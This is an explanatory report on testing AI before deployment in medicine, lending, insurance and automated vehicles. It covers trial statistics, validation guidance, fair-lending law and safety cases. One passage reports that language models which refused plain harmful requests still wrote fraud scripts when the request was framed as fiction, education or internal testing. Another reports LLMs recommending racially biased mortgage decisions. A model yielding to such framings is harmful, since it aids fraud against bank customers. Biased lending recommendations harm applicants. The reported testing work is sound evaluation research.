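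The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. *Augmentation or erosion* describes their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.1 when it was not, with the same rate of false positives.

The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer per woman. Chance could easily explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, although news reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) present it as a reduction. The researchers designed the trial to test only whether AI kept any increase in interval cancers below 20%, the limit they had decided beforehand to accept given the other benefits.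 The whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might have stayed hidden for years or never caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. Interval cancers were therefore a good choice for the main measure.

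Even this trial doesn't establish how well the software would work at another hospital. It took place in one country with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The software has also changed since. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7, which gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in a set of past cases, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version is probably better, but a clinic that buys it still needs to check how many women's mammograms it would send for a second reading.

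### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures come from a yearly survey of US hospitals. In 2024, ASTP/ONC found that 82% of those using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and 74% for bias. Far fewer had done so for all or most of them:

| Evaluated on local data | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
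|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |

People still often quote 2023 figures showing that 61% of hospitals checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These come from a separate analysis of the same survey, which Healthcare Dive reported. They cover only the 1,696 hospitals that used predictive models, although *Moving beyond the benchmarks* implies that they cover all 2,425 that answered. The 2024 figures also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals whose models run outside the health record, and reported 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third of hospitals did not check accuracy, check bias or monitor results for most of their models.

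All these figures are self-reported and unchecked, with one person, usually the chief information officer, answering for each hospital. Only about 3% of hospitals reported evaluating none of their models for accuracy, while 15% didn't know. Many of that 15% probably do little testing, since someone who had commissioned a test would likely remember it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 16.8% of hospitals in 2024 were unsure who had developed their models.

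The question also covers data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large chain can truthfully answer yes if the chain tested the model at its main teaching hospital, whose patients may be quite different from the small hospital's own. Only about half of hospitals replied, and those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. The researchers weight the results to allow for this, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured.

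Hospitals in larger systems are more likely than independent hospitals to test their models for accuracy, and the gap is growing. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger system evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 66% the year before. Among independent hospitals, the share fell from 44% to 41%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons for not testing models, including cost, a lack of skilled staff and a belief that testing isn't required. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that suppliers should provide ready-made testing tools and that governments should fund shared ones. It also raises the question of whether a hospital that can't afford to test a model should use it. Ruling the model out would be hard on a rural hospital with no specialist on duty at night, but an untested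 model may give its staff false confidence when they have nobody to ask.

### Generative AI

Hospitals have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The 32% often cited for 2024 is not comparable, because it counted only AI built into the health record. By that narrower definition, use rose to 61% in 2025. The most common tool, used by 73% of hospitals, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

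Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. That figure doesn't measure whether they tested the generative AI, but it is a reason for concern. These hospitals will find little help in the research literature. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which only 5% used real patient data and 0.2% looked at administrative tasks.

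A hospital can test a note-writing tool with the methods it would use for a sepsis model. With patients' consent, it could record 200 consultations, have the software draft notes that won't be used in care, and ask clinicians to compare each draft with the recording. They would count what the software left out and what it invented, and rate how much harm each error could do. The sample should include patients with strong accents and those who speak through an interpreter, because speech recognition may be less accurate for them. The hospital could then plant a few errors in practice notes, such as a wrong dose, and see how many the doctors correct before they sign.

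## Assessing a credit or insurance model before launch

Two US bank regulators issued joint guidance on checking models in 2011, and large banks usually have a team that does this work, which they call independent validation. Validation mainly protects the bank from losing money. Lenders need separate tests to find out whether a model treats applicants fairly, and US lenders have had less legal reason to run them since July 2026.

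### Validating a credit model

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a $10,000 personal loan will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes what validators should examine. The bank first judges how material the model is, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. A model that decides every personal loan needs a full validation. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify and monitor it.

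Validators then examine whether the design makes sense. If the model uses the time an applicant has spent at one address, the developers should be able to explain why that predicts default and whether it mostly penalises renters. When a model is too complex to check from theory alone, the guidance suggests measuring how much each input contributes to the score, or comparing the model with others.

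The data checks should look for information that the bank would not have when someone applies. For example, a count of calls from debt collectors predicts default very well, but only because the borrower has already fallen behind. Validators should also ask how the developers handled applicants the bank refused, since it never saw whether they would have repaid. Credit bureau records can help by showing whether those people repaid a similar loan from another lender.

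Next comes a test on loans from a later period than the training data. Suppose the bank trained its model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on 6,000 loans from 2024:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 60 | 90 | 3% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 150 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 15% |

The credit model ranks borrowers correctly, so its AUROC could be high, but defaults were 50% higher than it predicted. If the bank earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 10.7%. The bank expected to make $40,000 on the riskiest group but would lose $240,000. It should recalibrate the model or stop lending to that group.

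A stress test estimates what would happen in worse conditions. If a recession doubled the 2024 default rates, the middle group's rate would reach 15% and the bank would lose money on that group too. The bank could decide beforehand to tighten the cut-off when unemployment passes a certain level.

The validators should also set limits on use. A model built for personal loans may fail on small business loans, and SR 26-2 advises further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new purpose. It says that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use" but accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank that does this should cap the number of loans and set a deadline for completing the validation, because the exception could otherwise last for years.

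All this depends on "effective challenge", the guidance's term for criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. A validator may lack independence if they report to the head of lending, and lacks standing if the head of lending can ignore their objections. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier. Even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret, the bank has to understand the design and compare the model's predictions with real outcomes.

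### What changed on 17 April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks should consider it if they rely heavily on complicated models.

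The new guidance lets banks match the amount of checking to the risk. Its definition of "model" is narrower than the one in SR 11-7, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule such as "refuse anyone who missed a payment last year" could fall outside the guidance, although it might turn away thousands of people. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

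SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A more basic limit is that the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. In the example above, a default costs the bank $5,000, but refusing someone who would have repaid costs only $600 in lost earnings. The bank can refuse about eight good borrowers to avoid one default and break even. A validator who considers only the bank's finances has little reason to object, even if most of those eight belong to one ethnic group.

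### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI models, including most credit-scoring models. A bank that uses a language model to read payslips and recommend a decision has to work out suitable controls for itself.

The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request. It does list a 4 November framework for examiners called "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

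In that framework, the OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at, and suggests that controls should depend on what happens if a system fails. A simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no new expectations for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask about, such as testing, suppliers and human oversight.

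American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece published before the framework, argues that the agencies were right to stop applying the old rules to language models but wrong not to replace those rules. It also predicts that examiners will ask about these systems anyway. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank should therefore validate a language model that affects lending as thoroughly as it would a credit score.

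### Fair lending law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Until this year, the regulation recognised disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others. A lender could defend such a policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet that need.

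The CFPB removed this "effects test" effective 21 July 2026. In its summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, it now holds that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB argues that the act's wording concerns how lenders treat people and does not mention the effects of their policies. Consumer advocates reply in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators have supported the test for 50 years. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

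Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not treat people differently because of race, or deliberately use a neutral input as a substitute for it. Liability for disparate impact may also remain under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state laws. A lender that offers mortgages and car loans across the country therefore can't safely stop testing either kind of loan for disparate impact.

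In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Joy Campbell. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. This could plausibly predict repayment, but according to the attorney general, it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A lender can find such problems before launch by checking how each input affects each group.

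Four organisations are challenging the federal rule in a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 May in the federal district court in Washington. Two are non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The other two, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that supply statistical analysis and software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The two companies could lose business if lenders stop testing, but that doesn't affect whether the CFPB has read the act correctly.

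The rule also gives lenders a reason not to check whether an input stands in for race, because a lender that finds such an input and keeps it may find it harder to argue that it did not intend to discriminate.

### Estimating race from name and address

US mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders to ask. They can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. It combines census data on surnames with data on where people live:

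**P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product for every race**

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 25% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans.

| | Share of surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimate |
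|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Black | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 | 71% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |
| **Total** | | | **2.80** | **100%** |

Based on surname alone, the applicant is probably white, but adding the address makes it more likely that they are not. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It is also less accurate for people who took a spouse's surname, have a rare surname or belong to more than one group.

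The tester can then count this person as 0.71 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one, and add up the fractions to get an approval rate for each group. This method can hide a large gap even if every probability is correct. For example, a lender might have 2,000 applicants, all Black or white. Half live in an area where everyone is given an 80% chance of being Black, and half in an area where that chance is 20%. The lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants in both areas.

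1. The first area has 800 Black and 200 white applicants, so the lender approves 480 + 160 = 640.
2. The second has 200 Black and 800 white applicants, so it approves 120 + 640 = 760.
3. The estimated Black approval rate is (0.8 × 640 + 0.2 × 760) / 1,000 = 66.4%.
4. The estimated white approval rate is (0.2 × 640 + 0.8 × 760) / 1,000 = 73.6%.

The true selection-rate ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The estimated ratio is 0.90, which passes easily.

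Some testers instead treat anyone whose estimated probability of being Black is above a threshold, such as 80%, as definitely Black. This tends to overstate disparities, because the people it picks out mostly live in segregated areas, where incomes are often lower and refusals more common. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) found that the threshold method generally exaggerated disparities in mortgage data, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting by probability tended to understate them.

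A lender should therefore report both estimates. If it also offers mortgages, it can test the method on its mortgage applicants by comparing their estimated race with the race they reported, though these applicants may differ from people who want a car loan.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict default about equally well, and some refuse fewer people from a disadvantaged group. To find these, developers can remove or replace one input at a time, change the model's settings, or train it to reduce both its errors and the gap in refusals between groups. They use race, or an estimate of it, only to train and compare the models, and the finished model never receives it as an input.

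Suppose a lender tests four models on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 8,000 are white and 2,000 are Black. It sets each model's cut-off so that the model approves 6,000 borrowers, and it uses the same $600 gain and $5,000 loss as before.

| Model | White borrowers approved | Black borrowers approved | Selection-rate ratio | Defaults | Profit compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 64% | 44% | 0.69 | 240 | – |
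| B | 63% | 48% | 0.76 | 243 | −0.7% |
| C | 62% | 52% | 0.84 | 258 | −4.5% |
| D | 60.5% | 58% | 0.96 | 312 | −18% |

The lender has little reason to prefer A to B. A count of 240 defaults could easily change by 15 through chance alone, so three extra defaults are almost no evidence of a real difference. Model D costs so much that few people would expect a lender to adopt it voluntarily. Model C is the hardest to judge, because it would approve 160 more Black borrowers than A at a cost of about $100,000, and statistics can't determine whether that cost is reasonable.

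This test also covers only people who got a loan. The models might differ more among applicants the lender used to refuse, so the lender could try the new model on a limited number of them first.

People disagree about how far a company must search for a less discriminatory model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that because equally accurate alternatives usually exist, companies in areas such as lending and housing should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why nobody can define that duty with numbers alone. A model that looks fairer and equally accurate on one set of data may not remain so on new applicants, and a company can search only so efficiently. They conclude that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. Some lenders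 also worry that choosing a model for its effect on one racial group could itself count as discrimination.

The online lender Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its lending model. The firm found an alternative model with smaller racial disparities, but the two could not agree on whether it was accurate enough to be a realistic replacement. The monitoring ended in 2024 with that disagreement unresolved.

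A lender can avoid part of this argument by deciding before the search how many models to try and how much profit it is willing to give up. It should also record which models it rejected and why. Without that record, a validator can't tell whether the lender searched thoroughly or stopped at the first model it liked.

### Language models and mortgage applications

A language model can discriminate in lending decisions even if it wasn't trained to make them. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

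The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. In the main experiment, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. The gap was widest at low scores, where the model approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. Several generations of models from three companies showed disparities. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

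Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 swap tests, which included lending cases, found no significant differences when only the names changed. That is encouraging, but their study isn't a replication, because it used newer models and different applications. The instruction that worked in 2024 might have no effect on a different model. A lender can repeat the original experiment on its own system with a few hundred old applications. It should include cases close to the cut-off, because approving nearly every strong applicant leaves little room for discrimination among them.

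### Testing an insurance price

Insurers are more likely to charge someone a higher price than to refuse them, so approval rates may reveal little about how a model treats different groups. A better test compares each group's claims with the premiums it pays. Suppose one group pays an average of $1,000 and claims $700, while another pays $1,200 and claims $720. The first group gets back 70% of its premiums and the second only 60%. At the first group's ratio, the second would pay about $1,029, so its higher claims explain only about $29 of the $200 difference in premiums. Higher administrative costs might explain some of the rest, but the insurer should have to show that they do.

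New York's insurance regulator expects more than a comparison of this kind. In its July 2024 circular letter on AI and outside consumer data, it tells insurers to check whether a system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, they must have a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation and look for a less discriminatory variable or method. These steps closely resemble the effects test the CFPB has now dropped for credit.

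### What official surveys measure

Surveys by regulators show that AI is common in finance, but they provide much less information about how well firms test it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK firms in 2024 and found that 75% already used AI. 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, mostly because it came from outside suppliers. A firm that only partly understands a model will struggle to judge whether its design is sound.

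The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners reported in 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed used AI. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reported in 2024 that half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the surveys defined AI differently and counted an insurer that uses AI to sort its post the same as one that uses it to set prices.

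### Markets without a testing rule

In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to install automated systems against money laundering and fraud, giving banks 18 months to comply and other institutions 24. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, point out that the order requires yearly audits after launch but doesn't specify any test before purchase. They cite a central bank report that 87.5% of Nigerian financial technology companies already use AI to detect fraud. The same report gives 62.5% for customer service chatbots. These figures are exactly 7/8 and 5/8, so the survey may have been small.

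Researchers tested six commercial language models on a set of 150 messages they had put together, of which 66 are modelled on genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment companies, 58 are scams and 26 are suspicious. A local fraud expert checked every label, which mattered because some genuine alerts look odd to an outsider. Several models classed most of the genuine messages as suspicious or fraudulent. A customer who asked such a system about a real payment could get a false warning or have their account restricted.

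The test also included 160 requests for help with fraud, some presented as fiction, education or internal testing. Models that refused ordinary harmful requests still wrote complete fraud scripts when the researchers framed the request in certain ways. General safety tests contain no Nigerian bank messages, so they would probably have missed both problems.

The test has only 66 messages labelled genuine, all imitations of real alerts, so it can't measure a model's error rate precisely. It is still enough to reject a model that gets most of them wrong. A bank could build a similar test from its own alerts in a few days. European banks also have reason to build one, because the EU AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk list and so doesn't require this test either.

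## Assessing an automated vehicle before it carries the public

A robotaxi company can't test its software on old journeys the way a lender tests a new model on old loans. The lender knows who repaid, but if the company's vehicle had braked earlier than the human driver did, everyone nearby would have reacted differently. The worst crashes are also too rare to show up in a few months of test driving. The company therefore has to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

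A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) explains that the developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. The claims apply only within the vehicle's operational design domain, so test results from dry streets in Phoenix do little to support a claim about snow in Boston.

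### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a company plans a night service on lit city streets with a 35 mph speed limit, in dry or wet weather but not in snow or fog. It claims, among other things, that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night.

To yield, the vehicle has to detect a pedestrian early enough to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), it travels about 8 metres if the software takes half a second to react. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

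- **Dry road, braking at 5 m/s²:** 15.6² / 10 = 24 metres, or 32 metres with the reaction time
- **Wet road, braking at 3.5 m/s²:** 15.6² / 7 = 35 metres, or 43 metres with the reaction time

A vehicle that detects pedestrians 40 metres away would stop in time on a dry road and hit them on a wet one. The company decides to require detection at 50 metres, and the rest of the branch follows:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
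|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away | Night tests with adult, child and wheelchair dummies in light and dark clothing | A parked van hides the pedestrian |
| It predicts that they will cross | Recorded crossings, replayed in simulation | Someone hesitates, then runs |
| It stops in time | Braking tests on wet and dry surfaces | Worn tyres |
| It slows or pulls over if its sensors can't see well enough | Tests with a dirty lens or a failed sensor | A fault that the vehicle's self-check doesn't notice |

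The parked van exposes a gap in the argument. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres away, the vehicle can stop in time on a dry road only if it is travelling at 22 mph or less (5 metres to react and 10 to brake). The branch therefore needs a fifth claim, with its own tests, that the vehicle slows down beside anything that could hide a person. An assessor should spend most of the time looking for gaps like this one, because the company's staff have strong reasons to think the argument is finished.

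A full case must also cover more than the vehicle's behaviour. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the argument about the product from arguments about the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the case itself. Good braking results, for example, are less convincing if the company can't show which software version produced them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends developing the argument alongside the vehicle. A team that discovers the parked-van problem at the design stage can still change how the vehicle chooses its speed.

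### What the standards contribute

Four standards cover different parts of the assessment. One of them, ISO 26262, is the older standard for vehicle electronics and deals with faults, such as a brake sensor that fails. Another, ISO 21448, deals with harm when nothing is broken, as when a working camera can't pick out a person in dark clothing. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and keep reducing the number of dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

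ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. A developer uses it to decide what the training data must contain, how to test the trained model and what to do about its remaining errors. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. It gives developers and assessors long lists of topics that the case should address, including maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, but sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test miles. A company can follow all four documents and still have an unsafe vehicle if its evidence is poor.

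### The evidence, in order

The company starts with a **hazard analysis**, in which it lists the ways the vehicle could hurt someone and works back to the causes, including deliberate ones such as altered road signs. It is hard to know when the list is long enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission proposal for judging this under the planned UN rules. Assessors would look at the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, because none of these alone can show good coverage.

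**Simulation** then lets the company run each scenario thousands of times. The company can take one recorded near miss and vary the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the position of parked cars, without endangering anyone.

**Closed-track tests** use the real vehicle, with dummies in place of pedestrians. These tests are slow, so testers repeat only a sample of the simulated scenarios, mainly to check the simulator. If the simulated vehicle stopped four metres short of the dummy but the real one stops only one metre short, testers can't trust the other simulated results until they know why.

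**Road tests with a safety driver** add situations that nobody planned. When the driver takes over, engineers have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done, since the takeover may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe manoeuvre. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, because a company can reduce it by choosing easier roads. Under another proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during road testing and, if the driving system played a part, show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

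The last step is **driverless service in stages**. The company might start by carrying its own employees in ten vehicles on a few quiet streets, then expand only if the results meet criteria it set beforehand. Each new type of road or weather changes the operational design domain, so the company must revisit the hazard analysis.

### Why road miles can't settle the matter

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. The fleet needs enough miles that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

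**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles**

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were the same as that of human drivers.

Critics have disputed the method. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the 275 million mile figure only slightly, to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage models from RAND and others use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But the 275 million figure doesn't depend on a bell curve, and the 8.8 billion figure assumes about 96 deaths, enough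 for a bell curve to be a good approximation.

A bigger problem is that software changes, so miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's. Large mileages also accumulate too late to inform the decision to launch. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Waymo had begun carrying the public years earlier.

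A fleet's injury rate can be tested much sooner than its death rate. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show, with the same 95% confidence, that its injury rate is no higher. But a fleet could avoid most low-speed bumps and still be worse than people at avoiding the rare, high-speed crashes that kill. A low injury rate is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that the death rate is low.

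### How simulation can mislead

Simulation can cover rare dangers that road tests miss, but someone has to estimate how often those dangers occur on real roads. Suppose a simulated vehicle hits the pedestrian in 2 of every million ordinary crossings, and in 300 of every million where the pedestrian steps out from behind a van. If 1% of real crossings are from behind a van, the overall rate is about 5 per million. If the true share is 5%, the rate is about 17 per million. The simulation results are the same in both cases, so only observation of real streets can show which overall rate is right.

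The simulated world may also be simpler than real roads. Its cameras may not suffer from glare or dirt, and its pedestrians may never stop or turn back halfway across the road. The simulator can't test how the vehicle handles a danger that nobody has included. An assessor should keep some scenarios secret so that developers can't tune the software to them.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the planned UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. For the night service, this could mean agreeing on an acceptable difference, then comparing 50 simulated stops with 50 on the track, including some on wet roads and some for people in dark clothing.

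### Do driverless fleets crash less than people?

The best-known peer-reviewed comparison is Waymo's own study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano et al., 2025), which compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety standards, reports the results as 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

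An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers overall. The human figures include old cars without automatic braking, which could exaggerate the difference. But the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the analysis compared Waymo only with recent models that have modern driver assistance.

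Differences in crash reporting are harder to correct for. Robotaxi companies have to report many minor bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. Researchers can raise the human figures to allow for this, but the result then depends on the estimate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead uses a range of assumptions about which crashes would have reached the police. Comparisons of serious injuries are less affected, because few go unreported.

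Some comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers use badly mismatched data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warns readers about the comparison. The incidents include near misses and software anomalies and come from several places, but the mileage covers only California.

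People also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas Britain's draft standard is the safety of a "careful and competent" driver. If careful drivers have half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's 85% reduction would be a 70% reduction against them, which is still large.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, though much of it relies on the company's own data. The evidence on deaths is weak, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The findings also don't transfer to other companies' vehicles, which may have different sensors and software.

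### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

A good average could hide a higher risk for some pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on street images. All eight missed children significantly more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 percentage points. On average, the detectors missed men about as often as women, and people with light skin about as often as people with dark skin.

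The first version, released in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reached a different conclusion about skin tone. It reported that detection was 7.52 percentage points worse for people with darker skin, and news outlets repeated the figure. The gap for children was 19.67 points, almost the same as in the later version. Anyone citing a skin-tone gap from this research should check which version it came from. An average can still hide a gap in poor light, so a night service needs its own test.

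These results may not hold for robotaxis. The tests used single images, while many robotaxis also use lidar, which measures distance with lasers and doesn't depend on street lighting. A moving vehicle also gets many chances to detect the same person. Suppose a detector misses a child in 40% of images and an adult in 20%. If the images were independent, it would miss the child in five consecutive images about 1% of the time, and the adult about 0.03% of the time. Both rates are small, but the child is now 32 times as likely to be missed as the adult, rather than twice as likely. Images taken a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so the real miss rates would be higher.

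Outsiders can't tell whether automated vehicles detect children as reliably as adults, because companies keep their detectors private. Waymo's lower rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't show this either, because it combines all ages. The company in the example could add to its safety case the claim that its vehicle detects children at 50 metres as reliably as adults, and test that claim with enough child-sized dummies to find any gap.

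### Which rules require a safety case

The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

| Rules | Status | Safety case required before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation for countries that use type approval | Draft until at least 30 January 2027 | Yes, once in force |
| UN global technical regulation | Approved in June 2026, not binding | Only where a country adopts the requirement |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Partly in force; full system expected in late 2027 | Expected through UN type approval |
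| US federal law | Bills and plans | No |
| California permits | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in | Yes |

A UN forum approved the two international texts in June. The binding regulation is still a draft, according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the approval. The regulation will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority will review the safety case, and that participating countries recognise each other's approvals. The EU is expected to build the regulation into its vehicle law, which matters because the AI Act's testing duties don't apply directly to vehicles.

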